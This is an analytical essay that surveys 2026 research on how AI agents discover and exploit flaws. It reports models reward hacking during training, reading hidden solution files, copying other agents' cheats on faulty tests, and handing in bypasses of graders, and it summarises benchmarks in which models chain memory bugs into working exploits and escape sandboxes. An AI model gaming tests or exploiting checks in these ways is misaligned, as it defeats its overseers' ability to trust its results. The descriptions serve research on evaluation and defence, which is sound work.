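In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when hacking becomes dominant during training. They did 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, with models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the instructions said that a function called run_tests() would check the code but did not show the function, so a model could write its own version that passed almost anything. In the other 20, a model could pass by returning the answers to the examples printed in the problem. The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses were hacks.

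A model's initial hacking rate did not determine when it reached the onset. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it, while others hacked very little at first and then changed quickly. The same starting model also reached it at very different times when the researchers changed the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of responses per problem.

More responses per problem could make the onset earlier, because they give a rare trick more chances to appear. If a model produces a trick once in 10,000 responses, the chance that it appears in a given training step is 2.5% with 256 responses per step and 9.7% with 1,024. Using more computing power to train a model can therefore also make the search for flaws more thorough.

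Exploitation also began earlier when easy problems came first than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems come late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks. This fits the experiments with judges, where exploitation took hold only on hard problems.

Sometimes a hack that was less common at the start became the most common later. In the runs with printed examples, most responses that passed only those examples were at first ordinary wrong solutions. Copying the printed answers was much rarer but eventually dominated, probably because the same trick works on many problems, whereas a faulty solution helps with only one. The simulation accounts for this by estimating how much a rewarded hack on one problem encourages hacks on others.

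That simulation, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, predicted the typical onset for eight new training set-ups of the larger model with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each set-up. The onset is therefore fairly predictable, but only with information about the whole training process.

Deng and colleagues' results are consistent with the findings on exposure, which compare tricks competing within one run, where the model and training method are the same for all of them. Exposure predicts the timing of exploitation less reliably when the model or training method changes. Even in the six runs with two seeded patterns, exploitation began after only 62% to 73% of the predicted number of steps. For the weakest-link argument, this means a low rate of hacking in an early test is weak evidence that a model will not find the flaw later in training.

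### Flaws in plain sight and hidden flaws

Agents that read can skip much of this search, so where people leave a flaw matters more. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text-based games in which the agent could also explore a small set of files. In some games one file contained the solution, and in others the agent could read the game's source code, which had a bug. The software automatically recorded whenever an agent used one of these planted flaws.

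The researchers varied how well the flaw was hidden, using the word-guessing game Wordle and six levels of concealment. At the lowest level, the instructions told the agent where the solution was. At the next, the agent had to list the files in its home folder. At the highest, the solution was in an encrypted file among many decoys, with the key in a separate folder. Hacking fell steadily as the solution became harder to find.

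Two of the five models read the solution every time when the instructions told them where it was, and never at any higher level. Listing the home folder takes a single command, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the difference. The models may not have looked, or they may have taken the directions in the instructions as permission to read the solution. The experiment measures finding a flaw and being willing to use it together, so it is an imperfect test of finding alone.

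Hacking also became more common in most models and games as the task became harder to complete honestly. The researchers made the games harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. With only two guesses left, one model read the Wordle source code and worked out that the game completed any short guess with letters from the secret word. An agent that expects to win honestly has less reason to read the code, so an agent that misses a flaw on an easy task may still find it on a hard one.

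An agent that remembers earlier attempts has to find a flaw only once, unlike a model that needs hundreds of rewards to learn a trick. When three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember earlier games, they often played several before using the hidden solution. After a model had used it once, it almost always used it again.

Skill at the games did not predict how often models hacked. Across 21 games, GLM-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 57% and 58% of the games in which they did not hack, but GLM-5.1 hacked in 26% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 10%. So two agents of similar ability can exploit the same flaws at very different rates.

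Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the same method to 89 realistic command-line tasks. They added an "admin" folder containing the solution and the tests. Agents again hacked more on harder tasks, even though their instructions warned them about possible vulnerabilities and told them not to exploit them. Half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of a run, which suggests that many agents found the folder while looking around at the start, before honest work had much time to fail. Real systems rarely keep the answers in a nearby folder, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents would find less obvious flaws.

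### What training adds to reading

Reinforcement learning can also change what a model does when it later reads about a new system. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after training to reason through problems. In every pair, the trained model gamed its task more often, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The increase was largest in coding tasks, averaging 301% compared with 43% in the others, possibly because much of the models' training had involved mathematics and code.

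Part of the increase comes from ability, because the untrained models had trouble getting far enough to cheat in the more complicated settings, such as the one with the empty file. The trained models also mentioned more often that they could score well without doing the task, although they may just have been more likely to write such thoughts down. The researchers could not tell how much of the effect came from tricks that had earned rewards in training and how much from a general habit of reasoning about how to score well.

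Giving a model more time to reason had a smaller effect. All six models tested gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to less gaming. Reasoning can help a model find a loophole, but it can also lead the model to conclude that it should not use one.

Both routes apply to regulatory loopholes. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, rebuilt 32 real regulations as simulations, leaving out the amendments that had later closed known loopholes. They rewarded a model for good outcomes under the old rules without telling it to look for loopholes. With reinforcement learning, the model rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes the amendments had closed, and 90.85% of the strategies the researchers collected matched a real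 amendment.

Most of this did not depend on learning from rewards. The same model found 53.75% when the researchers sampled an equal number of strategies from it in a single pass, with no training in between. On 20 invented sets of rules, single-pass sampling found 60.6% of the planted loopholes, compared with 52.1% for reinforcement learning. The real loopholes were already public, so the model may have remembered some of them, but the result still supports the view that a model with broad knowledge can propose many loopholes that lawmakers missed. The study did not show whether the strategies would work outside a simulation, because another language model played the part of the institutions.

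### How one agent's find spreads

An agent can exploit a flaw it did not find if another agent shows it how. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on programming problems in which one of the visible tests required a wrong answer. An honest agent could fail that test or report it. To pass, an agent had to break an explicit rule, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer.

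When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Every agent could already see the faulty test, so agents did not learn the flaw's location from one another. Approval seems to have mattered more. When 68 lone agents were told in one sentence that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 cheated without an example to copy, compared with 4 of 68 in a group given neither the sentence nor an example. But approval can't be the whole explanation. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats still cheated. They may have copied a method that worked, regardless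 of the reviewer's decision.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no work carried an "accepted" label. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the networks moved to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

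An agent's willingness to copy a hack depends heavily on the model. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) that copying takes both the ability to carry out a hack and the willingness to use it. In their tests, some leading models copied most of the time and others almost never did. An earlier Claude model was among the most frequent copiers, so the restraint of Claude Opus 5.5 may not extend to related models or to other kinds of hack.

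Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence about how cheating spreads than about how often an agent first finds a cheat. Among agents in teams of 256 who saw an empty record, 2 of 159 cheated, or about 1%. As a rough estimate, if each agent independently had a 1% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one of 256 would cheat is 92%. Copies of one model probably tend to notice and miss the same things, which would lower this figure. But only one member of a large group needs to find the cheat for it to spread, provided that the others see it and are willing to use it.

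### The most exposed flaw

In trial-and-error learning, the most exposed flaw matters first, even if it isn't the worst. That flaw can differ from one agent to another, whereas a chain has the same weakest link whoever pulls on it. *Which Loopholes Get Found* describes a set of three runs that used the same judge but starting models that had received different amounts of each pattern, and the models did not all exploit the same flaw first. Engineers who rank flaws only by potential damage may therefore start with the wrong ones.

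These results give the weakest-link view some support, since a single exposed flaw was enough to spoil a training run despite the judge's high average accuracy. But the unseeded runs count against the claim that one flaw is enough, unless the claim is limited to flaws the models can reach. In those runs, the models trained for 300 steps without exploiting a flaw in the judge that worked nine times out of ten.

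In the formula for the chance of at least one usable flaw, the usable share includes only flaws the agent finds. Suppose a path has 20 flaws that an agent could profitably use if it found them. If the agent has a 1% chance of finding each, λ (the expected number it finds) is 0.2, and the chance of finding at least one is 18%. If it has a 10% chance of finding each, λ is 2 and the chance is 86%. Ten agents that search independently at 1% each, and share what they find, reach about 85%. Using ten times as many agents can therefore help almost as much as making one agent ten times as likely to find each flaw.

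For an agent that reads, none of these experiments gives a measure as exact as exposure. The nearest equivalent would be how often the agent looks in the right place multiplied by how often it then recognises the flaw. Both depend on the agent's ability, on how hard the honest task is and on what other agents have left for it to see. The weakest-link view is therefore strongest for flaws that are easy to see or that another agent has already shown to work, and weakest for flaws that an agent would have to come across by chance many times before learning to use them.

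## Turning a flaw into the result the agent wants

Finding a flaw seldom gives an agent what it wants immediately. A browser flaw may only crash a tab, and an agent that wants the files on the computer still has most of the work to do. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI agents can do that work, using 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The agent gets the source code, a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it. To succeed, it has to run code with privileges it should not have and use them to read a secret value, normally within two hours.

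In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 started from five lines of code that crashed a debugging version of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the normal version. The agent first found a variant that let it read slightly past the end of a block of memory. It used this to work out where V8 kept other data, then became able to read any memory it chose, and finally made V8 run a program that fetched the secret. Each stage supplied what the next one needed. When the researchers switched the standard defences back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer reach the secret. The flaw was still there, but the defences blocked some of the later stages.

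### Any path, but every step

An agent may take any path that leads to its goal, but every step on that path has to work. If pᵢ is the chance that step i works once the earlier steps have worked, the chance that the whole path works is

- P(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

An attacker's chain of steps has a weakest link too, which people who use the phrase against defenders tend to forget. An attack that needs ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, works 35% of the time. If each step has a 50% chance, the attack works once in 1,024 attempts, or about 0.1% of the time. An attack can never be more likely to succeed than its hardest step, so one with nine certain steps and one at 1% works 1% of the time.

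Small gains in reliability compound over a long chain of steps. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, those results would correspond to success rates of about 99% and 95% per step, so a gain of about four percentage points per step would more than triple the success rate of the whole attack. Ten attempts are too few to estimate these rates precisely, and an agent can often retry a failed step.

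### A thousand tries, or one try a thousand times

An agent with a low chance of success on each attempt can make up for it by trying many times, provided that the attempts are independent and not repeats of the same failed one. A thousand independent attempts at the ten-step path, with a 50% chance of success at each step, give about a 62% chance of succeeding at least once.

Most real cases probably lie in between, because some steps depend on the target and others on the agent's approach. If the target doesn't run the vulnerable version of a program, every attempt that relies on that version fails. The table shows what happens when some of the ten steps have the same outcome in all thousand attempts and the rest vary independently.

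| Steps with the same outcome in every attempt | Chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| Two | 25% |
| Five | 3% |
| All ten | 0.1% |

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a paper for the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, asks what would change if AI made attempts independent. Today's large-scale attacks mostly come from worms and networks of hijacked computers that repeat one technique, so against a given target they typically all fail or all succeed. AI agents might make each attempt different. If each of n defences fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attacks gets through all of them is

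- L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attacks have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a breach. Five million attacks would make a breach almost certain, but about 16 more defences of the same quality would bring the chance back to one in a thousand. Lohn concludes that modest additions to a defence can offset exponential growth in the number of attacks.

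The addition is modest only compared with a millionfold increase in attacks. Few organisations could run 26 separate defences, and Lohn acknowledges that each one may slow work down or annoy users. The defences also have to fail independently, which they don't if an attacker can switch off several with one stolen administrator password. Lohn works out what follows from assuming that AI makes attack attempts independent, but does not measure whether it does.

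ExploitGym's results allow a rough check of whether agents succeed independently. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 exploited 120, and 91 of these were the same. If the two models' successes had been unrelated, only about 21 would have been the same. Together the models exploited 186 vulnerabilities, whereas unrelated successes would have given about 256. Wang and colleagues stress that the models complement each other, and together they did exploit more than either did alone. But even models from different companies mostly succeeded on the same flaws, probably because some are much easier to exploit than others and some can't be exploited at all. An attacker who sends a thousand agents against one hard flaw should therefore expect a much lower chance of success than the formula for independent attempts gives. Sending them against a thousand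 different flaws would bring the chance closer to that figure.

#### Attackers that learn

Attempts can also be better than independent, because an agent may learn from its failures. Suppose that once an agent has beaten a defence, that defence stays beaten. On Lohn's model, an attacker then needs on average

- n(1 − p) ÷ p

failed attempts to get through all n defences. For ten defences at 50% each, that is ten failures, compared with roughly a thousand for an attacker who has to beat all ten afresh in a single attempt. Learning therefore undermines layered defence far more than sheer numbers do. Lohn's answer is that each failure also gives the defender a chance to notice the attacker and repair what is broken.

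ExploitGym allows this kind of learning because an agent can reset the target to a clean state and try again. So its success rates are a better guide to what an agent can prepare on its own copy of a program than to how it would do against a live system it can't restart.

### The intruder's mistakes

Some security professionals criticise the saying that an attacker needs to be right only once. In *The worst truism in information security* (2018), the security engineer Alex Gaynor argued that it is false, and harmful because it suggests that any defence short of perfection is worthless. Many useful defences leave the flaw in place but add steps between it and the attacker's goal. A sandbox, which confines a program to a small part of the computer, may force an intruder to find a second flaw to get out. If a website stores passwords only in scrambled form, a thief who copies the file still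 doesn't have the passwords.

Monitoring reverses the saying. An intruder who has to stay hidden must avoid every mistake, because one can alert the defenders before the intruder has achieved anything. In the arithmetic above, each step must now also go undetected. Ten steps that each work 90% of the time all succeed 35% of the time, but if each also has a 5% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack, the figure falls to 21%.

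Gaynor is right about a single path, but the saying is about the choice between paths, and it holds to the extent that an intruder has many. Monitoring also limits that choice, since defenders who catch an intruder on one path may shut the others. All of this depends on somebody seeing the alarm and acting in time. Gaynor also warns that developers tend to overestimate how hard their protections are to get round, and recommends having experts attack them to find out.

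### Bypasses that earned nothing

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how often an agent can find something to exploit and still get nothing for it. The researchers gave AI agents 20 large programming tasks, such as writing a C compiler or a working copy of the chat service Slack, with limits of two to ten hours. In 13.8% of 1,300 runs, the agent took at least one step towards cheating, such as probing the checking program or opening a file that held the solution. In 132 runs, the agent handed in work with a clear bypass of the checks, but none of these runs earned any reward.

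The agents failed because they had to fool several different checks. Hidden tests checked the work, scans searched for forbidden shortcuts, and on some tasks another AI agent opened the finished product in a browser and tried to use it. Where a task had both kinds of scoring, the reward was the lower of the two results. This is Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, applied to the defender's advantage. Some cheating runs might have passed many individual tests, but one failed check was enough to reduce the reward to zero.

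The result is weaker evidence about checks that nobody has hardened. Before accepting a task, the researchers had an AI agent look for ways to cheat on it and fixed the flaws it found. They cite other work in which more than 15% of the tasks in five well-known benchmarks had checks that agents could cheat. The audit could also recognise only bypasses that left traces, so an undetected one may have earned a reward. The 132 bypasses were not fully independent either, because GPT-5.5 handed one in on 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 on 0.5%, and attempts were concentrated on tasks that asked agents to rebuild existing software. Even if they had been independent, a true success rate of up to about 2% could easily have produced no successes in 132 bypasses.

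### Why attackers leave most critical flaws alone

The record of real attacks seems to favour the usability objection. In 2025, around 4,000 vulnerabilities received a critical rating, the highest severity level. That year the US cybersecurity agency CISA added around 240 vulnerabilities to its catalogue of those that attackers have used, about one for every 17 rated critical.

The two groups only partly overlap, because CISA also adds vulnerabilities from earlier years and some with lower ratings. And it can list only flaws that someone has noticed being exploited. The ratio is still a fair sign that attackers leave most serious flaws alone. The flaws may be too hard to turn into anything useful, or attackers may have no reason to bother, since an intruder with one working way in doesn't need a second. If the latter is common, the weakest-link view predicts a low share of exploited flaws.

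The shortage of skilled people that Aitel pointed to is another explanation. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, likewise describes exploit development as the step that scarce expertise has held back most. AI models could ease that shortage, but an attack also takes other steps, such as choosing targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

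### How often AI models build a working exploit

Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*.

Xiao and colleagues then tested newer models on flaws that Mozilla and Microsoft had already fixed. The models received the fix, which shows roughly where the flaw is, and had to trigger the flaw before building an exploit. They had three tries at each stage.

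| Fixed flaws | Model | Flaws triggered | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 in Firefox's JavaScript engine | Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 |
| 21 in the Windows kernel | Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 triggered nearly as many flaws as Mythos Preview but exploited far fewer. On Windows, it came close in several attempts and had most of the parts of an exploit, but could not combine them into a working one. A test that measured only crashes would have made the two models look similar.

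Microsoft had rated exploitation as less likely or unlikely for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and fully exploited at least one, so ratings based on what human researchers can do may poorly predict which flaws are usable. However, the Firefox test ran the JavaScript engine on its own. Taking over a computer through the real browser would normally require another flaw to escape the browser's sandbox.

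Repeated tries helped less than the three-try format might suggest. In 50 tries at each of the 18 Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview triggered seven of them every time, so it didn't need extra attempts at those seven. Opus 4.8 triggered only one every time. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that such reliability is valuable to an attacker who may get only one chance. They describe a V8 flaw for which the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time and Mythos Preview built one that worked almost always.

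That flaw comes from ExploitBench, a benchmark that divides exploit development into 16 capabilities, from triggering a flaw to running any code the attacker likes. All the models could trigger the 41 flaws in it. Mythos Preview reached the last capability on 21 of them, and no other model did so on any with the benchmark's standard software.

#### With the defences on

ExploitGym's main results come from programs whose standard defences the researchers had switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 17% of the vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 on 13%. When the researchers repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of its 157, GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120, and Claude Opus 4.6 on none.

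So defences that remove no flaws stopped most of the exploits, as Gaynor would expect. But the 45 successes were 5% of the benchmark. At that rate, an agent that encountered 20 independent flaws would have about a 64% chance of exploiting at least one. The chance would be lower if the same defences protected several of them.

The agents were also good at switching to other flaws. With the defences off, Mythos Preview obtained the secret 226 times, 69 of them through a flaw other than the one it was given. GPT-5.5 obtained it 210 times, 90 of them through a different flaw. Usually the agent found a more powerful flaw nearby while studying the first. Less often, it decided the first flaw was useless and looked elsewhere. The benchmark doesn't count these as successes, but they would satisfy an agent that cares only about the result. When the researchers extended the time limit from two hours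 to six, the strongest model kept finding exploits without a clear plateau.

#### Later models

Success rates rose quickly over the following months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym in November 2026, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, who reported 13% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI puts the same model at 25.95%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

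GPT-6 Astra, the general model behind GPT-6 Cyber, got a perfect score on ExploitBench in September. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that models may have seen material from public benchmarks during training. On a version that OpenAI rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The lower score is the better estimate of how Astra would do on flaws that nobody has written about yet. In a separate expert-led test, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and chained them to escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer, which is the step missing from the Firefox experiment.

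The largest count comes from Linux, where GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 with the same software around it. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the 948 as local privilege escalations, which give full control to somebody who can already run programs on the machine. An agent outside the machine would first need a way to run programs on it. But 948 working exploits in a single kernel make it hard to explain the gap between critical and exploited flaws mainly by saying that the unexploited ones can't be exploited.

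The ability is not limited to the companies with the strongest models, either. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working exploits for six Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

Most of these tests give the agent a flaw or the fix for one. Success rates are lower when the agent has to work out every step itself. BB Arena, a benchmark of 100 web systems, provides no source code or hints and counts a system as solved only if the agent proves all four steps of an attack. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports that the best model solved 22. The security company Irregular set objectives on real software and hardware without planting flaws or specifying a path. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model met 63%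 of the easy objectives, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, roughly two to four times the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model met any objectives in the most difficult group, called elite.

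## When exploiting a flaw costs more than it is worth

An agent that can exploit a flaw to get what it wants may still do better by leaving the flaw alone. The best-known argument for this comes from *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011), which asks why most internet users come to no harm if security is only as good as its weakest link. In a survey the paper cites, 90% of users shared passwords across accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked each year below 5%. There were about two billion users at the time, and far too few criminals for each user to have one looking for their weakest point.

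### Attacking one person and attacking millions

Florêncio and Herley compare two kinds of attacker. The first wants to rob one particular person, Alice. He considers every method and picks the one with the highest chance of success for its cost. That method exploits her weakest link, so Alice can't safely neglect any defence.

The second attacker uses one method on a large number of people, N, without knowing who will fall for it. Let pᵢ be the chance that the method works on person i, Gᵢ the amount he could take from that person, s the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, and C(N) the cost of reaching everyone. His expected profit is

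- (1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) − C(N).

Everybody's precautions affect whether an attack makes money, so the attacker faces something close to Varian's sum of efforts. If enough people take care, the attack loses money and nobody carries it out, so careless people escape too.

The second attacker would like to target only careless people, but he can't tell who they are. Targeting fewer people also saves him little. Florêncio and Herley suggest that a criminal might be able to send spam to 350 million people for $100, but couldn't reach 3.5 million for $1.

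Their main example is a bank account that holds $100 and has the name of the owner's dog as its password. Someone who knows this can easily take the money, but anyone else has to search for such accounts. Suppose that 1% of users choose their dog's name, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. If the three are independent, the trick works on one user in a million, so trying it on a million users brings in $100. Other criminals can easily think of the same trick. If 100 of them try it, they all get into the same accounts, and each makes $1 on average. A criminal then profits only if looking up the dogs' names and bank usernames of a million people costs less than $1.

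A flaw can also go unused because another is easier to exploit. Researchers found a way to use stolen European bank cards without knowing the PIN. Florêncio and Herley point out that criminals had little reason to use it, because European shops also accepted American cards, which lacked PIN protection.

The percentages in the dog example are invented, but the argument doesn't depend on their exact values. It explains how a flaw can be real, common and easy to exploit and still cause little harm, which is good support for the usability objection. But the argument is about average profit, and Alice's neighbour, who has met the dog, can still empty her account.

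### Why density matters so much to a criminal

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out what happens when good targets become rarer. He calls a target viable if attacking it yields a profit. Suppose a share d of the population is viable, a successful attack brings a net gain of G, and a failed one loses C. Attacking everyone is then profitable only if

- d > C ÷ (G + C).

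If 1% of people are viable, for example, the net gain has to be more than 99 times the cost of an attack.

When viable targets are rarer than this, the attacker has to choose people by visible signs, such as where they live or work. He should start with the most promising person and stop when the expected loss from attacking the next one exceeds the expected gain. The rarer viable targets are, the less likely a person with given signs is to be one, so he has to stop sooner and attacks a smaller share of the viable targets, who are already fewer.

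In Herley's worked example, the signs rank a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time, and a success gains nine times what a failure costs. The table applies his figures to 100,000 people, with a gain of $9 per success and a cost of $1 per failure.

| | 10% of people viable | 1% of people viable |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Viable people attacked | 8,180 | 340 |
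| Other people attacked | 16,380 | 1,287 |
| Profit | $57,240 | $1,773 |

A tenfold fall in density cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24 and the profit by a factor of 32. Without the signs, the attacker would break even in the first case and lose $90,000 in the second. The effect is larger when density is already very low. If a successful attack gains 100 times what a failed one costs, a drop in density from one in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims by a factor of about 1,000.

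Herley's result is consistent with the formula for the chance of at least one usable flaw, even though a tenfold cut in density hardly changes that chance if there are 50 usable flaws on average. The formula gives the chance that a usable flaw exists, whereas Herley's result is about whether looking for viable targets is worth the cost. An attacker who has to pay for every failure can go bankrupt even when there are many usable flaws.

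Herley's result holds only if failures cost the attacker something and he can't reliably tell good targets from bad ones. If failures were free, he would attack everyone. If he could identify viable targets perfectly, he would attack only them. In both cases, a tenfold fall in the density of viable targets would cut his profit exactly tenfold.

Herley argues that the second condition is hard to escape, because learning to recognise viable targets takes many examples of them, which are scarce when density is low. An attacker may also run out of money before succeeding. Suppose each attack costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds. An attacker with $10,000 can make 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance of spending it all without a success. If an AI agent could do the same work for 20 cents per attempt, $10,000 would pay for 50,000 attempts, and at least one success would be almost certain.

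### One target, and a goal other than money

Florêncio and Herley state that their model doesn't cover attackers who know their victim, who want something other than money, or who go after a single target. An AI agent working on a task may differ from the attackers they do model in all three ways.

An agent that needs a particular file has only one target, so the sum in the equation for expected profit has a single term (N = 1), and other people's precautions no longer protect anyone. The 2017 theft of records on about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax shows what can happen to a target worth singling out. As Murphy and Stone (2025) recount in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Equifax fixed a known flaw in its web software within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application two months later.

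Density still matters to an agent with one target, because it may not know which flaw will work. Suppose a share d of the things it could try would succeed, each attempt costs C, and success is worth V. If the agent tries them in no particular order, it needs about 1/d attempts on average, so searching is worthwhile when

- V > C ÷ d.

This is the same as Herley's condition for attacking everyone, since his net gain G is V − C. If each attempt costs $1 and a success is worth $500, the search is worthwhile when one attempt in 100 works, because a success then costs about $100 on average. If only one in 1,000 works, a success costs about $1,000 and the search isn't worth starting. When density falls tenfold, the search costs ten times as much unless the cost of an attempt also falls tenfold.

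The agent's goal matters as much as the number of its targets. In a later article, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley argues that turning access into money is usually the hard part of cybercrime. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief has to recruit people to accept the money and forward it by a method that can't be reversed. Each recruit is useful only once or twice. Herley also cites a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 but apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

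An agent that wants the answers to a test has none of these problems, because it is finished once it has read the answers. Herley's explanation of why people escape harm relies heavily on the costs that come after a break-in, and such an agent mostly avoids them.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a similar point about the AI systems that many financial firms might share. High costs would drive most profit-seeking criminals towards easier targets, but would hardly affect a state that wanted to cause disruption. The record of past attacks, most of them by criminals, is therefore a poor guide to what such a state would do.

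AI agents don't automatically belong in the same category as states. They work within limits on time and computing power, and their developers may have trained them to use both sparingly. But if neither its training nor its instructions penalize effort, an agent has little reason to conserve it before reaching those limits, even if exploiting a flaw costs money for whoever pays the computing bill.

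### Targets that only a shortage of labour protected

Cheap AI labour also changes which attacks are worthwhile for the criminals in the original argument. Herley's 2010 paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, divides attacks into those whose cost barely grows with the number of victims and those that take effort for each victim. The second kind makes sense only against people who are visibly worth more than average. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth because wealth is so concentrated, so an attacker who has to work on each victim ignores almost everyone.

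The same reasoning protected obscure software. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model for the value of an attack:

- value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

Much of the cost of exploiting a flaw is fixed, so attacking software with few users was seldom profitable. If each victim yields 25 cents, an exploit that costs $1,000 needs 4,000 victims to break even, while one that costs $10 needs 40.

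Carlini and colleagues tested how far AI had already lowered these costs by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet the source code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported a vulnerability in 54 of them. The researchers checked each report by hand and confirmed 19, three of them high-severity. One extension loaded its settings from a web address whose registration had expired, so anyone who bought the address could have controlled what users saw on other websites.

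The model's work cost $270, or $90 for each high-severity flaw. Companies with millions of users paid an average reward of $501 for a flaw of the same general type, so the researchers thought it very unlikely that attacking such small extensions was profitable yet. The $90 also excludes their time checking the reports, and the model couldn't build working exploits. But the researchers expected prices to fall. GPT-4o mini was already better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords in a collection of emails, at less than a hundredth of the price. A similar fall would cut the cost per flaw from $90 to less than $1.

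Murphy and Stone apply this reasoning to whole organisations. According to a British government survey they cite, only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Murphy and Stone think that many firms neglect security because they don't expect to be attacked, and that this was often a reasonable bet. Like Aitel, they think skilled people are the scarce resource, since there were always more vulnerable firms than criminals had time to attack.

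A fall in the cost of an attack matters more when many targets are worth just less than the old cost. Suppose twice as many targets are worth at least $500 as are worth at least $1,000, and the number doubles again each time the value halves. Cutting the cost of an attack from $1,000 to $10 would then make a hundred times as many targets worth attacking, even if nobody's defences got worse.

The risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) suggest the same for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. With AI assistance, the estimated number of criminals attacking small businesses rises, while the number attacking large ones hardly changes. For attacks on infrastructure, however, the models show a shift towards large targets. These are estimates, not counts of real attacks. They suggest that cheap labour from AI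 exposes neglected targets in some kinds of crime and makes valuable targets feasible to attack in others.

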